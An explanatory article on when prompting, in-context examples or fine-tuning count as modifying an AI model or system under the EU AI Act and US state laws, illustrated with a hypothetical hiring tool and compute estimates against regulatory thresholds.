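# When prompting a model counts as modifying it under AI regulation

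## Prompts, fine-tuning and the duties that follow a change

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on companies that make AI models and products, and lighter ones on companies that use them. A company that changes another company's model or product can become subject to the heavier duties, and some US state laws contain comparable rules. Under the AI Act, rebranding some products or giving them a new use is enough. For the models inside products, guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, concentrates on retraining, which alters the model itself through further computation. But companies also change what a model does by writing text for it, from a one-sentence instruction to several hundred worked examples. Such examples can sometimes shift a model's behaviour about as much as retraining would.

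Businesses already struggle to tell whether their changes count as modifying a model. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) describe a firm that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and changes only the prompts and the documents the chatbots can look up. They call this kind of business very common. The firm did not know at first whether these changes made it legally responsible for a model. Endal and colleagues put the possible fines for getting this wrong at up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue.

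### Ways of changing what a model does

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To produce text, software converts the existing text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set during training, when the developer's software runs enormous quantities of text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After release the weights normally stay fixed, and answering questions does not change them.

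The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software attaches, and any instructions. Many companies write standing instructions, called a system prompt, that their software places before every user's message. A bank might use one to stop its assistant from discussing investments.

A prompt can contain examples as well as instructions. It might list ten customer complaints, each followed by the department that handled it, and then an eleventh with the department left blank. A capable model will usually fill in a sensible department, even though nobody has described the sorting rule. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The word "learning" is slightly misleading, because the model uses the examples only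 to calculate each answer and retains nothing from them once they are removed from the prompt.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Here the company's software would run each complaint through the model, compare the predicted department with the real one, and adjust the model's weights, perhaps going through the whole set several times. The effect would remain even if the company then deleted the complaints.

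Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many companies use a less demanding method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product the software adds to W, so the model runs on W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If U has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and V has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Their product has the same shape as W and can change every number in it, but only in patterns that eight columns and eight rows can generate. The trained matrices are saved in a small file called an adapter, which the company can attach to the original model, detach, or swap for another. LoRA counts as fine-tuning here because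 it adds trained weights, even though the original weights stay unchanged.

These methods differ in what they leave behind.

| | What remains when a conversation ends |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | Nothing in the model |
| System prompt | The text, in the company's software, which sends it again with the next conversation |
| In-context learning | No effect, unless the next prompt contains the examples too |
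| Full fine-tuning | Changed weights, which shape every later conversation |
| LoRA | An adapter file, which shapes every later conversation for which the company attaches it |

Permanence alone does not separate prompting from fine-tuning. Ordinary products store data that outlasts a conversation without changing the model's weights. A chat service may keep logs of what users typed, and some services have a "memory" feature that saves notes about a user and inserts them into later prompts. Companies that run models often cache the intermediate numbers from a long prompt to avoid recomputing them for each request. A company can also use a system prompt full of examples in a product for years, or detach an adapter made by fine-tuning in a moment.

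### Models and systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act regulates both AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the usable product built around it, including prompts, tools, filters and an interface for input and output. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. The Act's definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, cover "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. A general-purpose AI model is roughly one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

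That gap matters for prompts because deciding whether a change modifies a model requires some idea of where the model ends. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to fill it in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, which specifies how a computer uses them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, a LoRA adapter is part of the model but a user's prompt is not. The paper is inconsistent about system prompts. Its discussion allows that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, while its summary tables list one as only an input, though both place it outside the model. Regulators do not have to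 follow this scheme, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to settle how large a change must be before it produces a new model.

The Act also distinguishes between companies by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company can be a provider without charging money. It can also be the provider of a system without having customers, because "putting into service" includes first use by the company itself. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. One company can be both, as when it builds a tool for its own staff. A downstream modifier modifies someone else's general-purpose model.

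How much hangs on the difference depends on the use. The Act reserves its most demanding rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes several uses in employment, education and credit; the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The provider's duties, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, begin before anyone uses the product. The provider has to

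- meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight
- run a quality management system and keep technical documentation
- put the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets those requirements
- sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system
- correct faults later on, and prove compliance if an authority asks.

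A deployer has fewer duties than a provider, and they concern running the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data under its control is relevant and representative. It must monitor the system, suspend use and report if a risk appears, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them, and must tell job applicants when such a system is helping to make decisions about them. For a firm with a small personnel department and no machine-learning staff, the main consequence of becoming a provider is having to produce the system's assessment, since a deployer can rely on one that someone else has carried out.

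None of this binds hiring tools yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start date for them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate and generally lighter duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and they have further duties if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A downstream modifier that becomes a model provider has to document only its modification, as Endal and colleagues explain. The two kinds of provider status are independent, so a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system without becoming the provider of the model inside it.

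Three more legal terms recur in the debate over when prompting counts as modification. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider means it to have, judged by the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples and sales material promote them. A substantial modification is a change to a system already in use or on sale that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For general-purpose models, the Commission has an indicative test called the one-third threshold, under which a modifier becomes a model provider if it uses more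 than a third of the computation that went into the original training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic.

### One hiring tool, built three ways

Suppose a firm has records of 500 past hiring decisions, each with the application and the outcome, and a licence to use another company's general-purpose model. It wants a tool that ranks new applicants for its own recruiters. It could build the tool in three ways.

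In version A the firm leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts all 500 decisions into the system prompt, followed by a request to rank the new applicants the same way. At 600 words per decision, the prompt is 300,000 words long, which fits in the models with the largest context windows. Caching reduces the cost of sending it each time.

In version B, the firm uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on the same 500 decisions. The system prompt can then be short, because the adapter stores whatever the model learned from those decisions.

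In version C, the firm writes only a short instruction to rank applicants against the job description. It does not use the 500 decisions in its personnel files.

Versions A and B draw on the same evidence, so if the firm's recruiters used to pass over older applicants, both versions could copy that pattern. Version C has no such pattern to copy, although it may have biases from the model's original training. One example in the European Commission's *Employment* is close to A and B. It is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or historical hiring data and produces scores and rankings for recruiters. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions and could push down candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

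Version C also closely resembles a published example. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a company that licenses a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that this company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, in a series whose supporters include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm summary, takes the same view of general-purpose tools and of agents that sift CVs.

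If that reading is right, the firm may face a provider's duties for its hiring system whichever version it builds. Whether the firm has also modified the model is a separate question, and the three versions differ on it. B changes the model's weights. A leaves them unchanged but may produce much the same rankings, and there is now a fair amount of experimental evidence on whether it does. If A and B do behave alike, should the law treat them the same way?

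There are four main answers. The first is that only a change to the weights modifies a model, so B counts as a modification but A and C do not. The second is that the change in behaviour is decisive, however the firm brought it about, so A and B must be treated alike. The third is that the law should consider the purpose the firm gives the model and the new risk that results, so the most important fact is that all three versions rank people for jobs. The fourth is that the company that made the model should control what its customers can do through both prompts and fine-tuning.

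## Where the EU AI Act and US state laws draw the line

The AI Act has two tests, neither of which mentions prompts or adopts any of these four answers outright. The test for high-risk systems depends on what a system is for and whether it still meets the Act's requirements, while the test for general-purpose models depends in practice on how much computation the modifier used. California and New York also measure computation, but their thresholds are so high that a company adapting someone else's model would rarely reach them.

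### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25(1) sets out three situations in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the company

- (a) puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- (b) makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk
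- (c) modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Point (a) requires no technical change. A recruitment agency that puts its own logo on a vendor's CV-ranking product becomes the provider, although the agency and the vendor can allocate the duties differently by contract.

Point (b) applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The buyer of that CV-ranking product could fall under it by altering the product, but someone who adapts a general office chatbot could not, because the chatbot was not high-risk before the change.

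Point (c) covers the chatbot. It expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. It does not require any particular technique, so a company could meet it with one sentence in a system prompt. The drafting is awkward because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's documents, which a customer does not write. But if only the original provider could change the purpose, point (c) would hardly ever apply to the third parties it names. Schnurr's reading is more workable because it allows a customer's own use to give the system a new purpose.

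Once any of the three situations arises, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, though it usually has to help the new provider.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Point (b) depends on the definition in Article 3(23), which has four parts.

A substantial modification must be "a change to an AI system". This wording does not exclude a change made through a prompt, since it refers to the system, not the model inside it, and does not mention weights, parameters or training. Parameters do appear elsewhere in the same article. In the European Commission's copy, training data is data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data helps to tune its "non-learnable parameters". The legislators could have used similar terms to limit substantial modification to retraining, but they did not.

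A recruiter who pastes a CV into a ranking tool is surely using the tool rather than changing it. Under Article 3(33) of the EU AI Act, the CV is input data, meaning data that a system receives and uses to produce an output. A system prompt is harder to classify. The model receives it as input with every request, but it is also part of the company's software and shapes every answer. Replacing it can change the product's behaviour for all users at once, which looks much more like a change to the system than pasting in a CV does.

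The definition covers only changes made after the system has gone on the market or into service. Everything before that is development. When the firm in the hiring example writes its first system prompt, it is building its own tool, and the definition can apply only if the firm edits the prompt after its recruiters have started using the tool.

The change must also be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. This gives vendors some control over what their customers can do without becoming providers. A vendor of hiring software could state in its assessment that customers may add up to 50 examples of their own. The vendor would then test the product with a range of such examples and record the results. A customer that stayed within those limits would not be making a substantial modification.

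Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Read strictly, "affect" could cover any new prompt that changes the system's accuracy by a percentage point, even if accuracy improves. A more natural reading is that the change must put in doubt whether the system still meets a requirement, for instance on accuracy, data quality or human oversight. The Act gives no numerical threshold for either reading.

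The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding like its articles, support a broad view of what can count as a change. Recital 128, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and a company can make either without changing the model's weights.

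Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The Act's exception for systems that continue to learn fits a system that updates its own weights as it runs. But suppose a firm adds each month's hiring decisions to the system prompt of its hiring tool. The tool's rankings could drift similarly even though the weights stay fixed. It is unclear whether such a tool "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. The answer may not matter much, because Article 3(23) excludes foreseen and planned changes from the definition of substantial modification for every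 kind of system. The firm would still need to describe the planned changes with some precision and assess their likely effects. Documentation that says only that the prompt may change would probably not be enough, since nobody can assess an unspecified change.

Suppose the firm in the hiring example had instead bought a finished CV-ranking product, for which the vendor had already carried out the assessment, and then pasted its 500 past decisions into the product's settings. If the vendor planned for this and tested it, the firm remains a deployer. If the vendor did not, and the examples lead the product to rank older applicants lower, the firm is likely to become the provider under point (b). The result would be the same if the firm had attached a LoRA adapter trained on those decisions.

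The Act does distinguish between the two methods in how it classifies data. The 500 decisions are training data if the firm uses them to train an adapter, because they help to fit parameters, but they fit the definition of input data if the firm puts them in a prompt. The Act's detailed rules on data quality mainly cover training, validation and testing data, while the deployer's duty to ensure that data is relevant and representative applies to input data. The same records, with the same bias, could therefore fall under different rules depending on how the firm used them.

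### Becoming the provider of a general-purpose model

The Act's articles contain no equivalent of Article 3(23) for general-purpose models. The idea that a modifier can become a model provider comes from the recitals. *Recital 97*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says these models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new" ones. *Recital 109* limits the modifier's documentation duty to the modification and suggests adding this information to the existing technical documentation. Neither recital specifies how large a modification must be for the modifier to become a provider.

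Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In a footnote, the Commission describes fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, which implies that there are others.

Up to this point, a prompt might qualify as a modification, since a long set of examples can give a model a skill it did not show before. A company could argue about whether that is a significant change in capabilities. But the Commission then gives an indicative criterion, the one-third threshold, which compares the computation the modifier used for training with the computation used to train the original model.

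Modifiers often do not know the original figure, because many developers do not publish it. If a modifier cannot reasonably find or estimate it, the Commission substitutes one of two fixed values:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

These come from figures the Commission uses elsewhere. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model that generates language.

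The Commission measures computation partly because it expects a modification on this scale to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. Such a modification would probably also use a lot of new data, which makes the Act's copyright and data-summary duties relevant. The Commission also reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so the same work could cross a fixed threshold for one model but not the other.

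All of this concerns training. The guidelines do not discuss prompting as a way of modifying a model, and the word "prompts" appears only in an example about a music generator that takes text prompts and lyrics. Prompting is also hard to include in the Commission's count of training compute. For ordinary general-purpose models, only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts, and a prompt does not update them. For models with systemic risk, the count also includes other work that improves capabilities, such as generating artificial training data. But the recital behind that broader count refers to work done before deployment, so it is hard to apply to a model reading a prompt in a finished product.

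The rule is less clear for a modification that falls below the threshold but changes the model a great deal. "Indicative" suggests that the threshold is evidence of a significant change and that the European Commission could look past it. The guidelines treat the 10^23 FLOP figure this way. A model below it can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it is capable enough, and a model above it can fall outside the category if it is not. The guidelines don't say the same about modifiers. The Commission's accompanying FAQ is closer to a fixed rule, saying that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The FAQ gives a company below that threshold good reason to think it is safe, though the Commission also describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of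 Justice.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must ordinarily document its changes, but its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover its own data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission and meet the further duties for such models, which include evaluating the model, managing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

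The Commission describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and expects few companies to cross it at present. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility for a model modified below the threshold seems to remain with the original provider, even if that provider had no part in the change. Orrick points out that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. It also identifies an exception for a company that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark.

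### The hiring tool in numbers

The three versions of the hiring tool show how far ordinary adaptation falls below the threshold. Suppose the firm's model has 10^11 active parameters, meaning it uses 100 billion weights to process each token (a word or word fragment). Its developer trained it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes it poses systemic risk. Each of the 500 past hiring decisions takes up 1,000 tokens, for a total of 500,000.

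The guidelines include a common approximation for the computation used to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from adding the operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model only reading a prompt skips the adjustment, so it uses about 2 × P × D operations, where D is the number of tokens it reads.

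Fine-tuning on the firm's 500 decisions three times processes 1.5 million tokens. At 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that takes 9 × 10^17 FLOP. Reading the same decisions once in a prompt processes 500,000 tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, which takes 10^17 FLOP. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a third of 3 × 10^25.

| | FLOP | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: reading 500 decisions once in a prompt | 10^17 | 1 in 100 million |
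| Version B: fine-tuning on 500 decisions, three passes | 9 × 10^17 | About 1 in 11 million |
| One-third threshold | 10^25 | |

These are rough estimates. LoRA needs less computation than the formula suggests because the software does not calculate adjustments for the frozen weights, so version B might use closer to 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which in many models grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 500,000 tokens, including it could make the figure for version A several times larger. With both corrections, the firm is still far below the threshold.

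Version B also falls far below the fallback thresholds. If the firm did not know how much computation went into the original model, its threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three million times what version B uses. The lower fallback, for models without systemic risk, is about 37,000 times what version B uses. To reach 10^25 FLOP by fine-tuning in three passes, the firm would need records of about 5.6 billion hiring decisions.

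Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning are both far below the one-third threshold, so the threshold does not distinguish between them. Nearly everything else that a company without a large computing cluster could do to a model is also far below it.

### What this means for versions A, B and C

Under the system rules, the firm becomes a provider whichever version it builds. If it starts with a ready-made assistant that was not high-risk and sets it up to rank applicants, it has changed the intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c), regardless of the 500 past decisions.

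If the firm has licensed only a model and built the rest of the tool itself, there is no earlier system whose purpose it could change. But the firm is still a provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3), even though only its own recruiters use the tool, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. If a vendor had instead marketed the assistant for ranking job applicants, the system would already be high-risk and the vendor would be its provider. The firm could then remain a deployer, as long as it did not rebrand or substantially modify the product.

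The firm does not become a model provider in any version. Versions A and C involve no training, and version B involves far too little to cross the threshold. Keeping the tool in-house would not have exempted the firm if it had crossed the threshold, because the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights.

It may also be unclear who modified the model in version B. Many developers let customers fine-tune through an online service, where the customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model and stores the result. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. If the firm used such a service, the developer might legally be the one who modified the model.

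After launch, the firm has to apply the substantial-modification test to its own changes. These include replacing the examples in version A's prompt, training a new adapter for version B, and rewriting version C's short instruction, for example to rank applicants on how long they are likely to stay. If the firm did not plan for such a change and it affects the tool's compliance, the firm needs a new conformity assessment.

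### Computation thresholds in California and New York

The American laws closest to the EU's rules on AI models cover the most powerful models and place duties on the companies that train them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

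In SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the phrase "other material modifications" only determines which computation counts toward the total. Even if the phrase is broad enough to include a system prompt with hundreds of examples, as it could be when read alone, processing the firm's 500,000-token prompt would add about a billionth of the 10^26 operations needed. SB 53 also defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation in training. The original developer's computation therefore does not count toward the total of a business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model on a modest budget. The model in the hiring example, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is not a frontier model under California law.

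SB 53 has a rule that is closer to the AI Act's substantial modification, but it binds only frontier developers. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer could count a major change to its system prompt or to the tools its model can use, or it could count only retraining.

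New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not cover a firm that writes prompts for somebody else's model. Neither did the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The main duties now fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

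SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt more directly with modification. It would have made a company the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations, close to the one-third share that the Commission chose the following year. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data.

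SB 1047 defined post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving the model access to tools or data. But if a company modified a covered model without fine-tuning it, the bill classed the result as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duties extended to derivatives. A prompt therefore could not have made its author the developer of a new model, however much it changed the model's behaviour. The Commission's guidelines lead to much the same result in practice, but readers have to infer it from a definition of training compute.

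### The law in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, and accounts of the date differ because several institutions had to act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July in the Official Journal. The EU published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July. A footnote in the Spanish edition (European Union, 2026) dates the European Parliament's position to 16 June and the decision of the Council, which represents the member states, to 29 June.

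The regulation left the wording of Articles 3(23) and 25(1) unchanged but postponed the rules that give them most of their effect. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for hiring and the other purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under certain EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

Under Article 111(2) of the amended Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply remains exempt until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could matter a great deal to companies building hiring tools now. If the firm puts its hiring tool into service in early 2027, it could keep using it after December without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change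 the design.

The regulation does not specify whether a prompt is part of a system's design. In version A, the 500 decisions determine how the tool ranks people, so it would be odd to call them a minor detail. But a firm that wanted to keep its exemption could describe them as content the tool processes, and replace them every year. Version B's adapter would be harder to describe that way. According to the recital on this point, a significant change obliges the provider to comply in full, so the firm has a strong incentive to define the system's design narrowly.

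The rules for general-purpose models are further along, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies are still waiting for official guidance on the system rules. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on the allocation of responsibilities in Article 25. A Commission text, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists both sets among its planned publications, but neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. These guidelines are where the Commission is most likely to say whether a new system prompt can be a substantial modification, and how much detail a provider needs to give about changes it plans in advance.

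The July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also appear to be unrevised. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, gives their publication date as 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. Changes may still come, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the fallback value for modifiers of such models would also rise, and prompting and ordinary fine-tuning would be even further below it.

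## The view that only a change to the weights modifies a model

The simplest of the four answers is that a company modifies a model only if it changes the weights or adds trained weights to them. On this view, the hiring firm modifies the model in version B but not in A or C, however differently A and C rank people. The Commission's way of counting computation comes close to this answer.

### The case for the weights

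The view depends on distinguishing a calculation from its inputs. In the earlier LoRA notation, W stands for the original weights and UV for what the adapter adds.

| | Text the model reads | Weights it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 500 past decisions, a request to rank, new applications | W |
| Version B | A short instruction, new applications | W + UV |
| Version C | A short instruction, new applications | W |

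A and C differ only in the middle column. A developer's servers can run version A's prompt and a request for a bedtime story through the same copy of the weights in the same second. If every prompt produced a new model, that copy would be thousands of models at once, most lasting less than a minute.

Weights are also a definite object. A company can store them in a file, give the file a version number and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. An auditor can then check whether the file matches the original without judging the model's behaviour. In version B the original file would pass this check because LoRA leaves it unchanged, so the auditor would also have to look for an adapter.

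The duties of model providers also fit this view. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources, and a modifier has to document its changes and any new training data. The firm could do this for version B, but it has no training to describe for version A. It could provide version A's prompt, but most of that text is other people's job applications.

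Another argument is that fixing the weights also fixes the range of behaviour that prompts can bring out, so the original developer could in principle have discovered any of it before release. Fine-tuning changes that range after the developer has finished testing. In practice, though, a developer can test only a minute fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500,000 possible prompts of 500,000 tokens. The developer of the firm's model would find it about as hard to foresee the effect of 500 hiring decisions in a prompt as the effect of an adapter trained on them.

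Supporters of the view can also argue that if prompts counted, everyone who typed a question would be modifying a model. But most of those people would have no legal duties. To be a model provider, someone has to place a model on the market, and asking a question does not do that. Private users also fall outside the rules for deployers, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes personal, non-professional activity. A regulator could narrow the group further by counting only the standing prompts that companies build into their products.

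That would still leave a very large number of businesses, including the firm in Endal and colleagues' paper that sells GPT-4 chatbots with its own prompts. The regulator would have to decide how much prompting counts as modification. A page of instructions about tone presumably should not count, but it is hard to say whether 20 or 200 examples should.

### What the Joint Research Centre study counts as a modification

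The most direct support for the weights view comes from *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. To decide when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one under the AI Act, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose measuring how far its behaviour has changed, but they do not treat every cause of changed behaviour as a modification.

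| Technique | What it does | Does it modify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including few-shot examples | Changes the text the model reads | No |
| Scaffolding and tools | Adds software that organises the model's work or lets it use other programs | No |
| Sampling methods | Change how software selects an answer from the model's output | No |
| Fine-tuning | Trains some or all of the weights further, or adds trained weights | Yes |
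| Unlearning | Removes information from the model | Yes |
| Pruning | Removes parts of the model | Yes |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights with less numerical precision | Yes |

"Few-shot examples" are worked examples in a prompt, like the 500 decisions in version A. Pacchiardi and colleagues call prompting, scaffolding and sampling "system-level techniques" and accept that these may improve performance on some tasks. So they exclude prompts because of where the change happens, not because prompts have little effect.

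Some changes affect neither the system's answers nor the model's abilities, such as saving the model in a different file format or running it on different chips with identical results. A company can alter the file on its disk without modifying the model in any sense that matters to a regulator. The weights view therefore has to be about the values of the weights, not the file that holds them.

The list does not match the Commission's one-third threshold. The simplest form of quantisation requires no further training, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the amount of computation as an unsuitable measure of quantisation. Under the list, a company that quantises a published model to run on a laptop has modified it even if the model's answers barely change, while the hiring firm in version A has not modified its model even if its prompt reverses the order of the shortlist.

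A supporter of the weights view can reply that changing the weights is necessary for a modification to matter legally, but not sufficient. The Commission also asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and quantisation often would not. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view less simple, because although an auditor can see from the file that the weights have changed, someone still has to decide whether the change is significant.

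The boundary is also less clear for techniques between prompting and training. The study classifies prompt tuning as fine-tuning, even though prompt tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and only trains extra numbers that are placed before the user's text.

The study should not carry too much legal weight. It gives its four authors' opinion, not the Commission's, and they expressly leave open how far system-level components should count. They also say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Their list shows how some specialists use the word "model", but it does not establish that the AI Act has to use it in the same way.

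### Chatbots that adapt during a conversation

Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Pacchiardi and colleagues write that the European Law Institute, an organisation of legal scholars and practitioners, has suggested that this could include a chatbot adapting its answers to earlier turns in a conversation. They add the example of ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next.

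They reject both as examples of a model adapting because the software only changes the text the model receives. But in a footnote they accept that the system may be adapting, so they disagree with the European Law Institute less than it first appears.

The institute was also answering a different question, which was what software counts as an AI system. Its December 2024 response to a Commission consultation, which Christiane Wendehorst and Bernhard Nessler drafted, proposed a "three-factor approach", according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024). One factor is how much know-how a system creates while it operates, as the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) explains. The others are how much data or specialist knowledge went into development and how indeterminate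 the outputs are. The factors are meant to separate AI from ordinary software, not to identify who has modified a model, even though a chatbot that picks up a recruiter's preferences fits the know-how factor well.

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) offers a useful test by defining adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use. Once it has adapted, a system may give different answers "for the same inputs".

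Suppose a recruiter asks a hiring tool on Monday to rank three applicants. The tool saves notes on the recruiter's choices, and on Tuesday the same request produces a different order. On Tuesday the software placed the notes before the request, so the model received different text even though the recruiter entered the same words. This makes the system appear to have adapted. Given Monday's full text again, the model would calculate the same probabilities as before, and any difference in the ranking would come from chance in how the software picks words.

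Both sides can therefore be right. The system adapted but the model did not, because for the system "the same inputs" means what the recruiter typed, and for the model it means everything it processed.

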